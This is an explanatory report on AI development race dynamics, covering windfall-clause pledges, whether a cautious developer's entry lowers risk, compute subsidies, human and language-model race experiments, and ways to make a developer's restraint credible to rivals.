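Pledging to share winnings makes losing less bad, because part of the winner's prize goes to something the loser also values. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, if both developers pledge half their winnings to causes with $d = 0.2$, enmity falls to about 0.28. The leader can then raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.72 without the runner-up overtaking, which cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 28 percent. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 even though it gives away half its prize, because it is much more likely to survive.

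By the design that Bova and colleagues propose, a pledge by one developer alone does nothing. The clause takes effect only if all competitors have signed, so that nobody has to fear being the only one to give its winnings away. Their payoffs also show what would happen if a lone pledge were binding:

| Who pledges half its winnings | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.40 | 60% |
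| The runner-up only | 0.45 | 55% |
| The leader only | 0.57 | 43% |
| Both | 0.72 | 28% |

The leader's pledge does more than the runner-up's because the leader will win unless overtaken, and the runner-up decides whether to overtake based on how bad a win by the leader would be. Pledging alone also raises the leader's own expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.51. By contrast, a commitment to full safety does at least as much good when the runner-up makes it as when the leader does.

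In Gan's model, rivals gain nothing from a winner's donations, so a pledge by one developer would weaken only that developer's motive to race. If all three developers gave away two thirds of the prize and got no satisfaction from giving, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent.

The benefit depends on rivals liking the causes. If the runner-up thinks the donations are as bad as the leader's own profits, the leader's lone pledge has no effect. Larks (2023) argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that it can even do harm, because a chief executive normally controls only a small part of a company's profits but might control the whole donation fund and spend it on political causes that rivals hate. Winning would then be worth more to the decision-makers, and losing would be worse. In the example, if the runner-up puts the leader's donations at $d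 = 0.8$, the leader's pledge raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 69 percent. Larks suggests that all developers name the same beneficiaries in advance.

A developer that pledges alone may also lose its lead, because investors can expect higher returns from a developer that has promised nothing. The original proposal discusses this under the heading *The Windfall Clause will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms*. In the example, the leader's pledge stops making the race safer once it shrinks the lead by 30 percent.

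Signatories might also back out. Bova and colleagues find that developers seldom want to leave the clause when they learn who is ahead, though the leader would like to weaken it. The temptation to leave is greater after the race. In a critique that Cullen (2022) posted as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike points out that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that courts may lack a satisfactory remedy if a developer breaks its promise. These doubts also affect the race itself, because rivals that expect the pledge to lapse feel no less enmity while they are racing, and so take no more care, even if the winner later pays in full.

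## Whether adding a cautious developer lowers the risk

A developer with a strong safety preference can choose not to race. Some join anyway, arguing that a dangerous race is less dangerous with a careful developer in it. They assume that others will build powerful AI whether or not they take part. They also argue that a careful developer at the frontier makes a safe winner more likely, or leads its rivals to take more care, and that these gains outweigh the pressure that one more competitor adds.

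In a passage that kouteiheika quoted in a Hacker News comment, Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet" and reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier and not leave it to others. OpenAI similarly says in its charter that it must work at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough. The blogger Philipp Dubach splits Anthropic's founding thesis into a claim that powerful AI is coming either way and a claim about what competing on safety would achieve, and calls the second "load-bearing".

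Developers also say that being at the frontier lets them do things outsiders can't. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that safety research depends on experiments with the most advanced models. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable. His main example was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which showed that frontier models pose serious risks to cybersecurity. Only a frontier developer could have produced this evidence, but Anthropic did so by building a model with those dangerous abilities.

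### A small example

Suppose that two developers are racing and that, as in the basic model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Whichever developer wins has a 30 percent chance of causing one. A careful developer, whose AI would have only a 15 percent chance, then joins the race. The extra competition makes the other two take fewer precautions, which raises their chance of causing a disaster to 35 percent. The percentages here and below are invented for illustration.

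If the newcomer is as likely to win as each of the others, the chance of disaster falls from 30 percent to

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 15\% + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 35\% = 28.3\%$$

Now change only the newcomer's chance of winning, from a third to a fifth. The chance of disaster becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{5}\times 15\% + \tfrac{4}{5}\times 35\% = 31\%$$

so its entry has made the race more dangerous. In general, let $d$ be the rivals' risk before entry, $\Delta$ the amount that competitive pressure adds to it, and $c$ the newcomer's own risk. Entry lowers the total risk if the newcomer's chance of winning, $w$, satisfies

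$$w > \frac{\Delta}{d - c + \Delta}$$

In the example, the newcomer needs at least a 25 percent chance of winning for its entry to lower the risk. If its AI had a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster instead of 15 percent, it would need at least a 50 percent chance of winning. If its example persuaded the rivals to restore the precautions they had dropped, $\Delta$ would be zero, and its entry would lower the risk even if its chance of winning were small.

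### Whether others would build it anyway

Even in the favourable version of the example, the careful developer's entry lowers the risk by only 1.7 percentage points, from 30 percent to 28.3 percent. A small chance that the other two would agree to stop if it stayed out is enough to outweigh that reduction. Suppose that chance is 10 percent and entry would eliminate it. Staying out would then leave a 27 percent risk, which is lower than 28.3 percent.

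The same arithmetic favours entry if having a cautious developer at the frontier makes a halt more likely. Anthropic has used its position to argue for transparency laws and chip export controls, though Amodei concedes that these measures are not enough.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. In a statement reproduced in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He told Time that colleagues had more or less resigned themselves to the race and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

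Yoshua Bengio quotes Coxon's account in an open letter to AI researchers (Bengio (2026), *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*) and answers that they do have a choice. This objection is serious because the belief that others will race is partly self-fulfilling. In an assurance game, each player builds because it expects the others to, so a careful developer that joins because it expects a race gives its rivals a reason to expect one too.

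### How much safer the careful developer is

Bengio notes that each American company claims to be the only one that will deploy AI morally. He rejects the claim and says that none of them is prepared to build AI safely.

Suppose each of the three developers in the example believes that its own AI has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster and that its rivals' AIs each have a 35 percent chance. Each then concludes that its own entry made the race safer, but they cannot all be right. If the true figure is 35 percent for all three, the third developer's entry raised the risk from 30 to 35 percent.

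Some Anthropic staff doubt that any AI developer is close to safe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key employees publicly endorsed Coxon's view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Anthropic could still be safer than its rivals, but the gap $d - c$ may be small, and the argument relies heavily on this gap.

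A newcomer may also become less careful once it is racing, since it has to attract investors and customers who could go to faster developers. Bengio accepts that people inside the companies have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks their safety work does too little to slow the race, and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

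### Giving the careful developer an advantage

The example assumes how much pressure a newcomer adds, whereas *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* derives the pressure from the developers' choices. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager keep the set of developers fixed, so they cannot test entry directly. They instead examine what happens when one developer gets cheaper computing power, which tests whether strengthening a cautious competitor makes the race safer.

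Each developer buys computing power, some for performance ($X_p$) and some for safety ($X_s$). These produce

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = \frac{A X_s^{\alpha}}{p^{\theta}}$$

A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance $p$. The odds against its AI causing a disaster are $s$, so $s = 4$ means four to one, or an 80 percent chance of safety. $A$ measures how productive safety spending is, and $\theta$ (theta) measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A safety-conscious developer believes $A$ is low.

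Jensen and colleagues set the true $A$ at 10, assume that a less cautious rival believes it is higher, and give one of the two developers computing power at half price. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the two beliefs are far enough apart, it is safer to subsidise the cautious developer than its rival. If the beliefs are closer, it can be safer to subsidise the rival. They also report in the abstract that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more cautious often lowers safety.

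Working through their equations for one set of inputs shows how this happens. Here only the winner can cause a disaster, which costs a developer nothing beyond the prize. Safety gets much harder as performance rises ($\theta = 2$), $B$ is 1, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are one half, and a unit of computing power costs 0.005. The cautious developer knows the true $A$, and its rival overestimates it:

| Rival's belief about $A$ | Chance of disaster, no subsidy | Cautious developer pays half price | Rival pays half price |
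|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17.8% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| 2 times too high | 21.9% | 22.4% | 22.9% |
| 10 times too high | 33.6% | 33.7% | 36.3% |
| 100 times too high | 49.3% | 48.3% | 54.1% |

With these inputs, helping the cautious developer is never worse than helping its rival, but it makes the race safer only if the rival is extremely overconfident.

In the second row, the subsidy raises the cautious developer's chance of winning from 46 to 51 percent. The rival responds by cutting corners, and the chance that its AI would cause a disaster rises from 24.6 to 26 percent. The same chance rises slightly for the cautious developer, because it buys more performance and its AI becomes harder to make safe. Together these changes raise the overall risk of disaster by about 0.8 percentage points. The cautious developer's higher chance of winning lowers the risk by only 0.3 points, because a disaster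 is only about 7 points less likely if it wins than if the rival does.

In the last row, the subsidy shifts the odds by about the same amount, but a win by the careful developer is now 45 points safer than a win by its rival. The shift therefore lowers the risk by 2.2 points, which outweighs the 1.2 points of added danger.

The result depends heavily on $\theta$. If safety gets no harder to achieve as performance rises ($\theta = 0$) and computing power costs 1 a unit, the same subsidy lowers the chance of disaster from 32 to 28 percent, even when the rival's belief is too high by a factor of only 2. In this case, cheaper computing power makes the subsidised developer's AI considerably safer, which outweighs the rival's corner-cutting.

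A very large subsidy to one developer also lowers the risk. As its computing power becomes almost free, its rivals can no longer compete, so it has no need to hurry and the chance of disaster falls towards zero. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the paper, explains that a small advantage can be worse than none, because the developer slightly behind gives up safety to catch up. Jensen considers price changes a weak tool and suggests giving discounts only to developers that pass a safety audit.

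The result for very different beliefs fails if every developer's AI can cause a disaster, not just the winner's. The cautious developer can then win and still suffer a disaster caused by its careless rival's AI.

### When a newcomer replaces nobody

In Gan's model, too, any developer can cause the catastrophe. A careful newcomer there adds a source of danger without removing another. To see the effect of entry, take the version in which each developer's hazard stays the same however many others there are. By Gan's formulas, two developers racing each other would then put about 35 percent of their computing power into research. They would finish in about 20 months, with a 56 percent chance of catastrophe. A third developer then enters:

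| What the newcomer does | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|
| Stays out | about 56% |
| Puts 0.06% of its computing power into research | 57% |
| Puts 5% into research | 65% |
| Puts 10% into research | 68% |
| Races like the others | 75% |
| Races, and makes everyone's safety research 1.5 times as productive | 59% |
| Races, and makes everyone's safety research 2 times as productive | 44% |

The newcomer cannot lower the risk through its own restraint, however careful it is. It can do so only by making its rivals safer. If it races as hard as they do, a method that makes everyone's safety research 1.5 times as productive is not enough to make up for its entry, but one that doubles productivity is enough.

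If an organisation outside the race discovered the same doubling and gave it to the two racing developers, the risk would fall to about 32 percent or less, compared with 44 percent when the discoverer races too. In this model, then, the case for joining depends on whether a developer has to race to find such methods. Kaplan's point about experiments on frontier models is a reason to think it does, at least for some methods, though a weaker one if outside researchers can get access to other developers' models.

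### A cautious public project

Fragmentation otherwise makes the race more dangerous in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, but they list "cautious public entry" among the policies that can improve welfare "in some environments". The Harris School of Public Policy's account of the work describes a government-sponsored project designed to put safety ahead of speed, which would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. The finding therefore does not extend to a private company that joins the race with good intentions and has to keep pace with the others. If such a company could convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, but companies only sometimes gain from such commitments.

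The earlier example of their critical market size suggests how a public project could reduce its rivals' incentive to race. At a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, firms raced because winning was worth −0.5 and losing −1.2. With the same payoffs, losing to a public project with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe is worth −0.2. A firm would rather lose to the project than win itself, so it has no reason to try to beat it.

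Adding a cautious public project lowers the risk only if the race is dangerous. If a firm's own AI has less than a 24 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the firm would rather win than lose, even to the public project. Each firm must also believe that the project is safer than its own AI, and if several private firms are racing, each still has reason to fear the others.

LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design, resembles such a project in some ways. It has no shareholders, and in October 2026 Bengio wrote that the governments of Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to its work. But Bengio describes LawZero as running its own race, to avoid a catastrophic loss of control. Because it is not trying to be first, it cannot calm the private developers by being likely to win. It could still give them safer methods without becoming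 another competitor.

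## What people and language models do in race experiments

Most of the models so far assume that developers work out their best responses. People may do something simpler, such as copying whoever is doing well or treating a rival as the rival treated them. Researchers have simulated copying and found signs of reciprocity in an experiment with paid participants. The experimental figures describe how people played a game. Like the models' figures, they are not estimates of real risk.

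### A race in which success spreads by imitation

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a population of players who meet in pairs and race. A safe player moves at speed 1 and pays a small cost each round. An unsafe player pays nothing and moves at speed $s$, but with probability $p$ a setback wipes out everything it has earned. The first to finish takes the prize, and players who finish together share it. From time to time a player compares its earnings with another's, and it tends to copy whichever strategy earned more. There are three strategies:

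- *Always safe*: the player never cuts safety.
- *Always unsafe*: the player never bothers with it.
- *Conditionally safe*: the player starts safe, then copies its rival's previous move.

In a short race, the prize dwarfs anything the players earn along the way. Two unsafe players share the prize just as two safe ones do, but they get it $s$ times sooner and keep it with probability $1-p$. Safety therefore pays everyone better if $s(1-p)$ is less than 1, which means

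$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{s}$$

Which strategy spreads is a separate matter. Suppose half the population is safe and half is unsafe. A safe player gets half the prize against another safe player and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player gets the whole prize against a safe player and half against an unsafe one, three times as much in total, and gets it faster. Safety spreads only if

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}$$

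If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, the two conditions create three ranges:

| Chance of a setback | Strategy that spreads | Strategy that pays everyone better | Effect on players of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | None |

With five players instead of two, the middle range extends to 94 percent because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe player, who then wins.

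The claim that regulation does harm below 33 percent depends on measuring welfare by the players' own average earnings, as Han and colleagues do. If each setback also caused outsiders nine times the player's loss, the same calculation would favour safety above 3.3 percent.

In a very long race, the earnings along the way matter more than the prize, and the problem can reverse, with safe play spreading where unsafe play would pay everyone better. With the payoffs that Han and colleagues use and no chance of detection, conditionally safe players displace unsafe ones once $p$ is above 25 percent, although unsafe play pays everyone better up to 50 percent. Always-safe players withstand unsafe ones only when $p$ is above 64 percent. Copying a rival helps in a long race because the copier loses ground only in the first round. In a short race, losing ground in that round is enough to lose the prize.

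### How people played

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* turns this model into a paid game. Experimenters had used such games to study climate risk and social dilemmas but not AI risk, according to Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*.

Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose a safe move, worth 1 step, or an unsafe move, worth 1.5 steps, and then both saw each other's move, position and accumulated risk. Races lasted at least five rounds and averaged about nine, because each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

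The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points. Each round paid at most 2.4 points. Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, a winner who had played unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 percent chance of a setback.

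The experimenters recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. Participants earned £2 plus a bonus of up to £5. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, 44 percent of them South African.

From the second round on, 56 percent of people's moves were unsafe, whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. The experimenters had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent. In a treatment they added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, the share was 64 percent.

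The state of the race did predict unsafe moves, though the experimenters looked for this only after their predictions had failed. The table shows how the odds of an unsafe move changed. Odds are the chance of an unsafe move divided by the chance of a safe one, so multiplying even odds by 1.8 raises the chance of an unsafe move from 50 to 64 percent. The last column comes from a second analysis, which allows for some pairs being more aggressive than others throughout.

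| What changes | Moves in the previous round | Odds of an unsafe move, main analysis | Odds, allowing for differences between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival played unsafe, not safe | Player was safe | × 1.8 | × 1.3 |
| Rival played unsafe, not safe | Player was unsafe | × 2.7 | × 1.8 |
| Player is one step further ahead | Both safe | × 0.74 | × 0.75 |
| Player is one step further ahead | Only the player unsafe | × 1.19 | × 1.07 |
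| Player is one step further ahead | Only the rival unsafe | × 0.92 | × 1.11 |
| Player is one step further ahead | Both unsafe | × 1.23 | × 1.35 |

People responded to unsafe moves with unsafe moves in both analyses, but the effect is smaller in the second. There, it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance when the player had been safe. Part of the apparent retaliation in the main analysis may come from two aggressive people happening to be paired.

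The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about a third higher for a player one step behind than for one who was level. This result is only just significant in the main analysis, and it disappears if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. After playing unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were if anything more likely to do so again. One likely reason is that unsafe moves are faster, so habitual risk-takers get ahead.

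### How language models played the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the two-player game to seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. They compared the first five rounds with those of the human players, and estimated which facts about the race best predicted each group's unsafe moves:

| Player | Unsafe moves | Best predictor of an unsafe move |
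|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's previous move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No single one |
| People | 56% | Rival's previous move |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% | Maximum risk for two, rival's previous move for one |

GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human average, but it chooses its moves differently. The rival's previous move carries 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5, at 51 percent, is the only model that relies on that move as heavily as people do.

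The models also played much more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into eleven common patterns of play. Human players produced all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. That model almost always played unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. The evolutionary version of the game predicts a similarly sharp switch, from 98 percent unsafe moves at a maximum risk of 60 percent to 2 percent at 90 percent, but people's play hardly changed between those levels.

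Two of the models also raced in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano played unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 percent of its moves, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 percent, so neither model's rate rose steadily with group size. But the payoffs in each round and the length of the prompt also changed with group size, so this is a poor test of its effect.

GPT-5-nano did behave in line with the human experiment's title, playing unsafe in 20 percent of its moves when leading and 33 percent when last. But when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, the order reversed, to 63 percent when leading and 50 percent when last. Across the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way, changing the sentence about the executive from the most cautious description to the most daring raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points.

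It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their detailed test of understanding on a different model, the small Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time.

### What happens to a player that is always safe

Neither experiment assigned anyone to play safe throughout, but the human results give a rough estimate of how rivals would respond to someone who did. Given that 58 percent of all moves were unsafe, the main analysis implies that people played unsafe about 46 percent of the time after a rival's safe move and about 67 percent after an unsafe one. The second analysis implies a smaller difference, with people playing unsafe roughly 55 percent of the time against a rival that is always safe and 65 percent against one that is always unsafe.

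People answered a safe move with a safe move only about half the time, which is not enough to protect a player that never takes risks. If its rival makes a single unsafe move, the rival stays ahead for good. A rival that plays safe half the time has a 3 percent chance of doing so in all five rounds of the shortest race. The safe player would nearly always lose and earn about 7 points, compared with 59 if both had played safe throughout.

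An always-safe player would still make the race somewhat less dangerous. Pham and colleagues report that human winners played unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, which means winners played unsafe about 66 percent of the time. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, an ordinary winner then has about a 40 percent chance of a setback, while a winner facing an always-safe player would have about a 30 percent chance. The whole reduction comes from the opponent's response to the safe player, since the safe player almost never wins.

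Being behind would not reliably protect the safe player either. Its rival would usually be in the lead, and being ahead made people more cautious only if they had played safe in the previous round.

A calculating rival would exploit an always-safe player more efficiently, by playing unsafe once and safe afterward. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, this carries a 10 percent chance of a setback and earns about 99 points on average instead of 59. Always playing safe is therefore not an equilibrium strategy at any of the three risk levels. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium among the simple strategies that the experimenters compare is for both players to be conditionally safe. Conditional safety resembles the threat to resume racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, though here the threat works only when the risk is high.

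Unconditional cooperators do better in larger groups than in pairs. Weber and Murnighan (2008), in *Suckers or Saviors?*, note that people in older two-player experiments tended to exploit a partner who always cooperated. They then looked at 35 four-person games in which each player chose, in each of six rounds, between keeping 60 cents and spending it to give all four members 40 cents each. Nine of the groups had at least one member who contributed every time. In the last four rounds, the others in those groups contributed 1.96 times on average, compared with 1.34 in the other groups. The consistent contributors earned $7.45, which was less than their groupmates earned but more than the $5.93 earned in the other groups.

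Consistent contributors might be a result of cooperative groups rather than a cause, so Weber and Murnighan later assigned such players to groups. Those groups also gave more, and even competitively inclined members responded, according to Kellogg Insight's *Consistent Contributors*. Weber and Murnighan think a steady example shows others what behaviour is normal.

This is the opposite of what happens in Gan's model, where one developer's restraint achieves less as the number of rivals grows. Weber and Murnighan's game has no prize for being ahead, so the contributor's generosity doesn't leave the others racing each other. Their result is better evidence about shared safety standards or published safety research than about slowing down.

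Committed players have much more influence in one simulation. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the evolutionary game on networks in which a few players have many more connections than the rest. In a long race, making the best-connected player out of a thousand always play safe was usually enough to lead the whole population to play safe. Committed players have far less effect when all players have the same number of connections. The few leading AI developers all compete with one another, which looks more like the equal case.

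### From strangers to companies

The tendency to respond to a rival's last move is the result most likely to apply to companies, because experimenters have found it in many repeated prisoner's dilemmas. It supports models in which developers watch each other and react over models in which each picks one speed for the whole race. The sizes of the effects are much less likely to apply to companies, partly because the prize was only £2.

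- *The disaster was private.* Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could take risks for free. In a race where one developer's mistake ruins everyone, losing offers no such protection.
- *Players saw everything.* They knew a rival's move and position after every round, whereas developers can hide some of their work.
- *There was always a rival.* The experimenters varied the risk but never removed the competitor, so they cannot say how much of the unsafe play competition caused.
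- *The players were individuals who could not talk.* Companies answer to investors and staff, negotiate with each other and have reputations to keep.

The role-playing game Intelligence Rising includes some of what the experiment leaves out, with participants playing governments and AI developers such as Alphabet and Baidu. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games held between 2020 and 2024. The developers usually ended up racing. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Cooperation usually happened only when a government stepped in, and deception was common even after an agreement to slow down.

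These are the recollections of three people who run the game, partly to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risks, and they had no comparison group. But they watched players negotiate for almost 200 hours, and being able to talk was not enough to make restraint spread.

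## What makes one developer's restraint credible to its rivals

Players of Intelligence Rising could talk to each other freely and usually ended up racing anyway. Rivals respond to a developer's restraint only if they believe the developer has really slowed down. They may also need to believe it will stay slow as long as nobody exploits its restraint, and speed up again if somebody does. The numbers below illustrate mechanisms and are not estimates of real risk.

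### Staying slow and being ready to race

In Gan's model of a three-developer race, two developers cut their research from 50 to 35 percent when the third almost stops, because each then has only one serious competitor. A threat by the third to resume racing would do harm, because rivals who expected it to return would have little reason to slow down.

In the pacing model of Fudenberg and Koh, that threat can be what keeps a rival slow. In the earlier example with two level developers and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.4 to the rival, while racing is worth 0.4167 if the developer never reacts and 0.3448 if it reacts at once. If the rival thinks there is a probability $\rho$ (rho) that the developer will react, racing is worth

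$$0.4167 - 0.0718\,\rho$$

This is less than 0.4 if $\rho$ is above 23 percent. The threat can therefore work even if the rival mostly doubts it.

A developer will find it hard to convince rivals both that it will hold back and that it will resume racing if they race. It could prove that it will never race again by selling its chips, but its rivals would then know that they could race unopposed. If it keeps everything ready for a quick restart, they may suspect that it plans one. A promise to hold back can meet both needs if it depends on something both sides can see, such as the rival's pace. The developer then has to show what it is doing, and both sides have to agree on who judges whether the rival has broken the condition.

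### When a costly signal tells rivals something

Any developer can announce that it is cautious, including one that hopes its rivals will slow down while it races ahead. A costly signal is an action that a cautious developer would take but a developer pretending to be cautious would not, because the pretender would lose more than it gained.

The two-player game from the section on the prisoner's dilemma shows how large the cost has to be. As before, winning is worth $W$, each player loses $D$ in a disaster, and $p$ is the chance that the first system built causes one. Suppose the rival holds back if it believes the developer is cautious, and builds otherwise.

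If the rival believes a cautious developer, both hold back and the developer gets 0. If not, both build and the developer can expect $-pD$. The rival's belief is therefore worth $pD$ to it. A pretender, with its own values $p'$ and $W'$, builds while the trusting rival holds back. It faces the same risk of disaster as when both build, but it is certain to come first, so the belief is worth $(1-p')W'$ to it. A signal that costs either type $k$ separates the two if

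$$(1-p')\,W' \;<\; k \;<\; pD$$

Suppose that winning is worth 1 and a disaster costs 9. The cautious developer thinks the chance of disaster is 20 percent, so it would pay up to 1.8 for its rival's belief. The pretender thinks the chance is 5 percent and would pay up to 0.95:

| Cost of the signal | Cautious developer's payoff with the signal (−1.80 without) | Pretender's payoff with the signal (−0.45 without) | Who sends it |
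|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.00 | Both |
| 1.2 | −1.20 | −0.70 | Only the cautious developer |
| 2.0 | −2.00 | −1.50 | Neither |

If the signal costs 0.5, both types would send it, so the rival learns nothing. The rival can tell which type it faces only if the signal costs between 0.95 and 1.8.

If the pretender values winning at 2 instead of 1, it would accept a cost of up to 1.9 to send the signal, and no cost would deter it without also deterring the developer that is sincerely cautious. A signal that costs both types the same therefore fails to screen out the developers that most want to win.

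A deposit works better because a pretender is more likely to lose it than a cautious developer is. Suppose the developer forfeits a deposit $F$ if inspectors conclude it is secretly building. They catch a real builder half the time and wrongly accuse a restrained developer 5 percent of the time. If $F = 4$, then on average the pretender loses 2, which is more than the 1.9 it hopes to gain, and the cautious developer loses only 0.2. Tan proposed a deposit to make developers wait before deploying, and rivals could also use it to tell which developers mean to wait.

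A signal shows what a developer wanted at the time. If the developer has already borne the whole loss, as with a delayed training run, the signal gives it no reason to stay slow next year, when it may have a new chief executive or more impatient investors. A deposit that the developer can still lose gives it a continuing reason to stay slow.

### What outsiders can check

The deposit works only if inspectors are usually right. Outside audits can therefore make it much cheaper for a cautious developer to signal restraint, and they are the most direct way to show that the restraint is real.

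Audits are less good at showing that a developer's restraint will last. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that developers both build AI and decide whether to stop, while outside evaluators can inspect it and warn but cannot stop anything. An evaluator may also keep quiet if the developer pays it or can end its access.

As a first step, they want developers to publish who can stop a training run and since when, how often a challenge has changed a decision, and whether anyone has ever used or tested the stop. One developer can do this alone without revealing anything about its capabilities. They also ask whether the developer would still stop if its competitors continued, which is what a rival most needs to know. Publishing an answer cannot guarantee that the developer would act on it, so they next propose a contract that lets an outsider stop the work,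 and then a law.

A developer can also publish how it divides its computing power. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan lists what an observer would have to see to check different rules:

| Rule | What an outsider must be able to see |
|---|---|
| All computing power serves customers | That none of it trains or improves models |
| Capability research stops and its computing power goes to safety | That capability research has stopped, and that the "safety" work really is safety work |
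| Minimum shares for customers and safety | How the developer classifies its computing power, and its published safety research |
| Research uses only models that are several months old | Which model the researchers use |
| The monthly hazard stays below a cap | Outside assessors' estimate of the hazard itself |

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country that pauses for a year while its rival races. If the leader moves its spare computing power to safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 percent. If it uses that computing power to serve customers, the chance falls only to 71 percent. Both figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. The more useful kind of pause is also harder to prove. Gan notes that outsiders can detect large amounts of computing power and tell training from serving customers, but that safety research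 is harder to tell apart from capability research.

Figures on research staff are weaker evidence of restraint, because a developer can move people back to capability research in a day and headcount matters less as AI models do more of the research. Any published figure also covers only what the developer chooses to count, so rivals would want an auditor to look for rented chips and undeclared projects.

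### Promises that a developer is able to keep

Rivals may doubt even a sincere developer's promise if it could prove impossible to keep. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan studies a regulator that promises to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and to delay no milestone by more than 12 months. A single developer that made both promises could likewise find them impossible to keep together, because nobody knows how productive safety research will be.

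In the example, the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed, so the developer has at most 30 months. Without safety research, the hazard from just operating the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so the developer has to halve it almost six times. If it put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, and all of them would take 17.2 months. At half that productivity they would take 34 months, so the developer would have to break one of its promises.

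Gan finds that no plan can keep both promises if productivity is below 57 percent of the assumed value. The plan described earlier, in which a developer does a year of safety research and then repeats its normal development path, keeps both if productivity is at least 69 percent of that value. It is unknown whether any plan can keep both when productivity is between these two figures.

If the developer promises only the ceiling, it can keep that promise by taking longer, perhaps much longer. Keeping to Gan's ceiling takes 25 months of lead if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Rivals could reasonably expect a company to abandon the ceiling before then.

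A promise about shares of computing power avoids this problem, because the developer can keep it whatever safety research achieves. A developer that gives 7.7 percent to capability research and 25 percent to safety research finishes 12 months late in every case. But if the safety research achieves nothing, this plan raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer spends longer operating dangerous models.

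Rivals can most easily believe a promise about what the developer does, but the public cares about how much danger remains. Gan also assumes that the developer follows the rule, which a rival would doubt.

### Charters, contracts and conditional offers

A legal obligation can keep a developer restrained after the people who chose restraint have left. A developer can write a limit into its charter, but its owners and directors can often change the charter, and they are the people who might want to race. A contract with an outside body is harder to escape if the developer would lose more by breaking it than it would gain by racing. The doubts about the Windfall Clause apply here too, because a developer that had won an enormous prize could afford a long legal fight.

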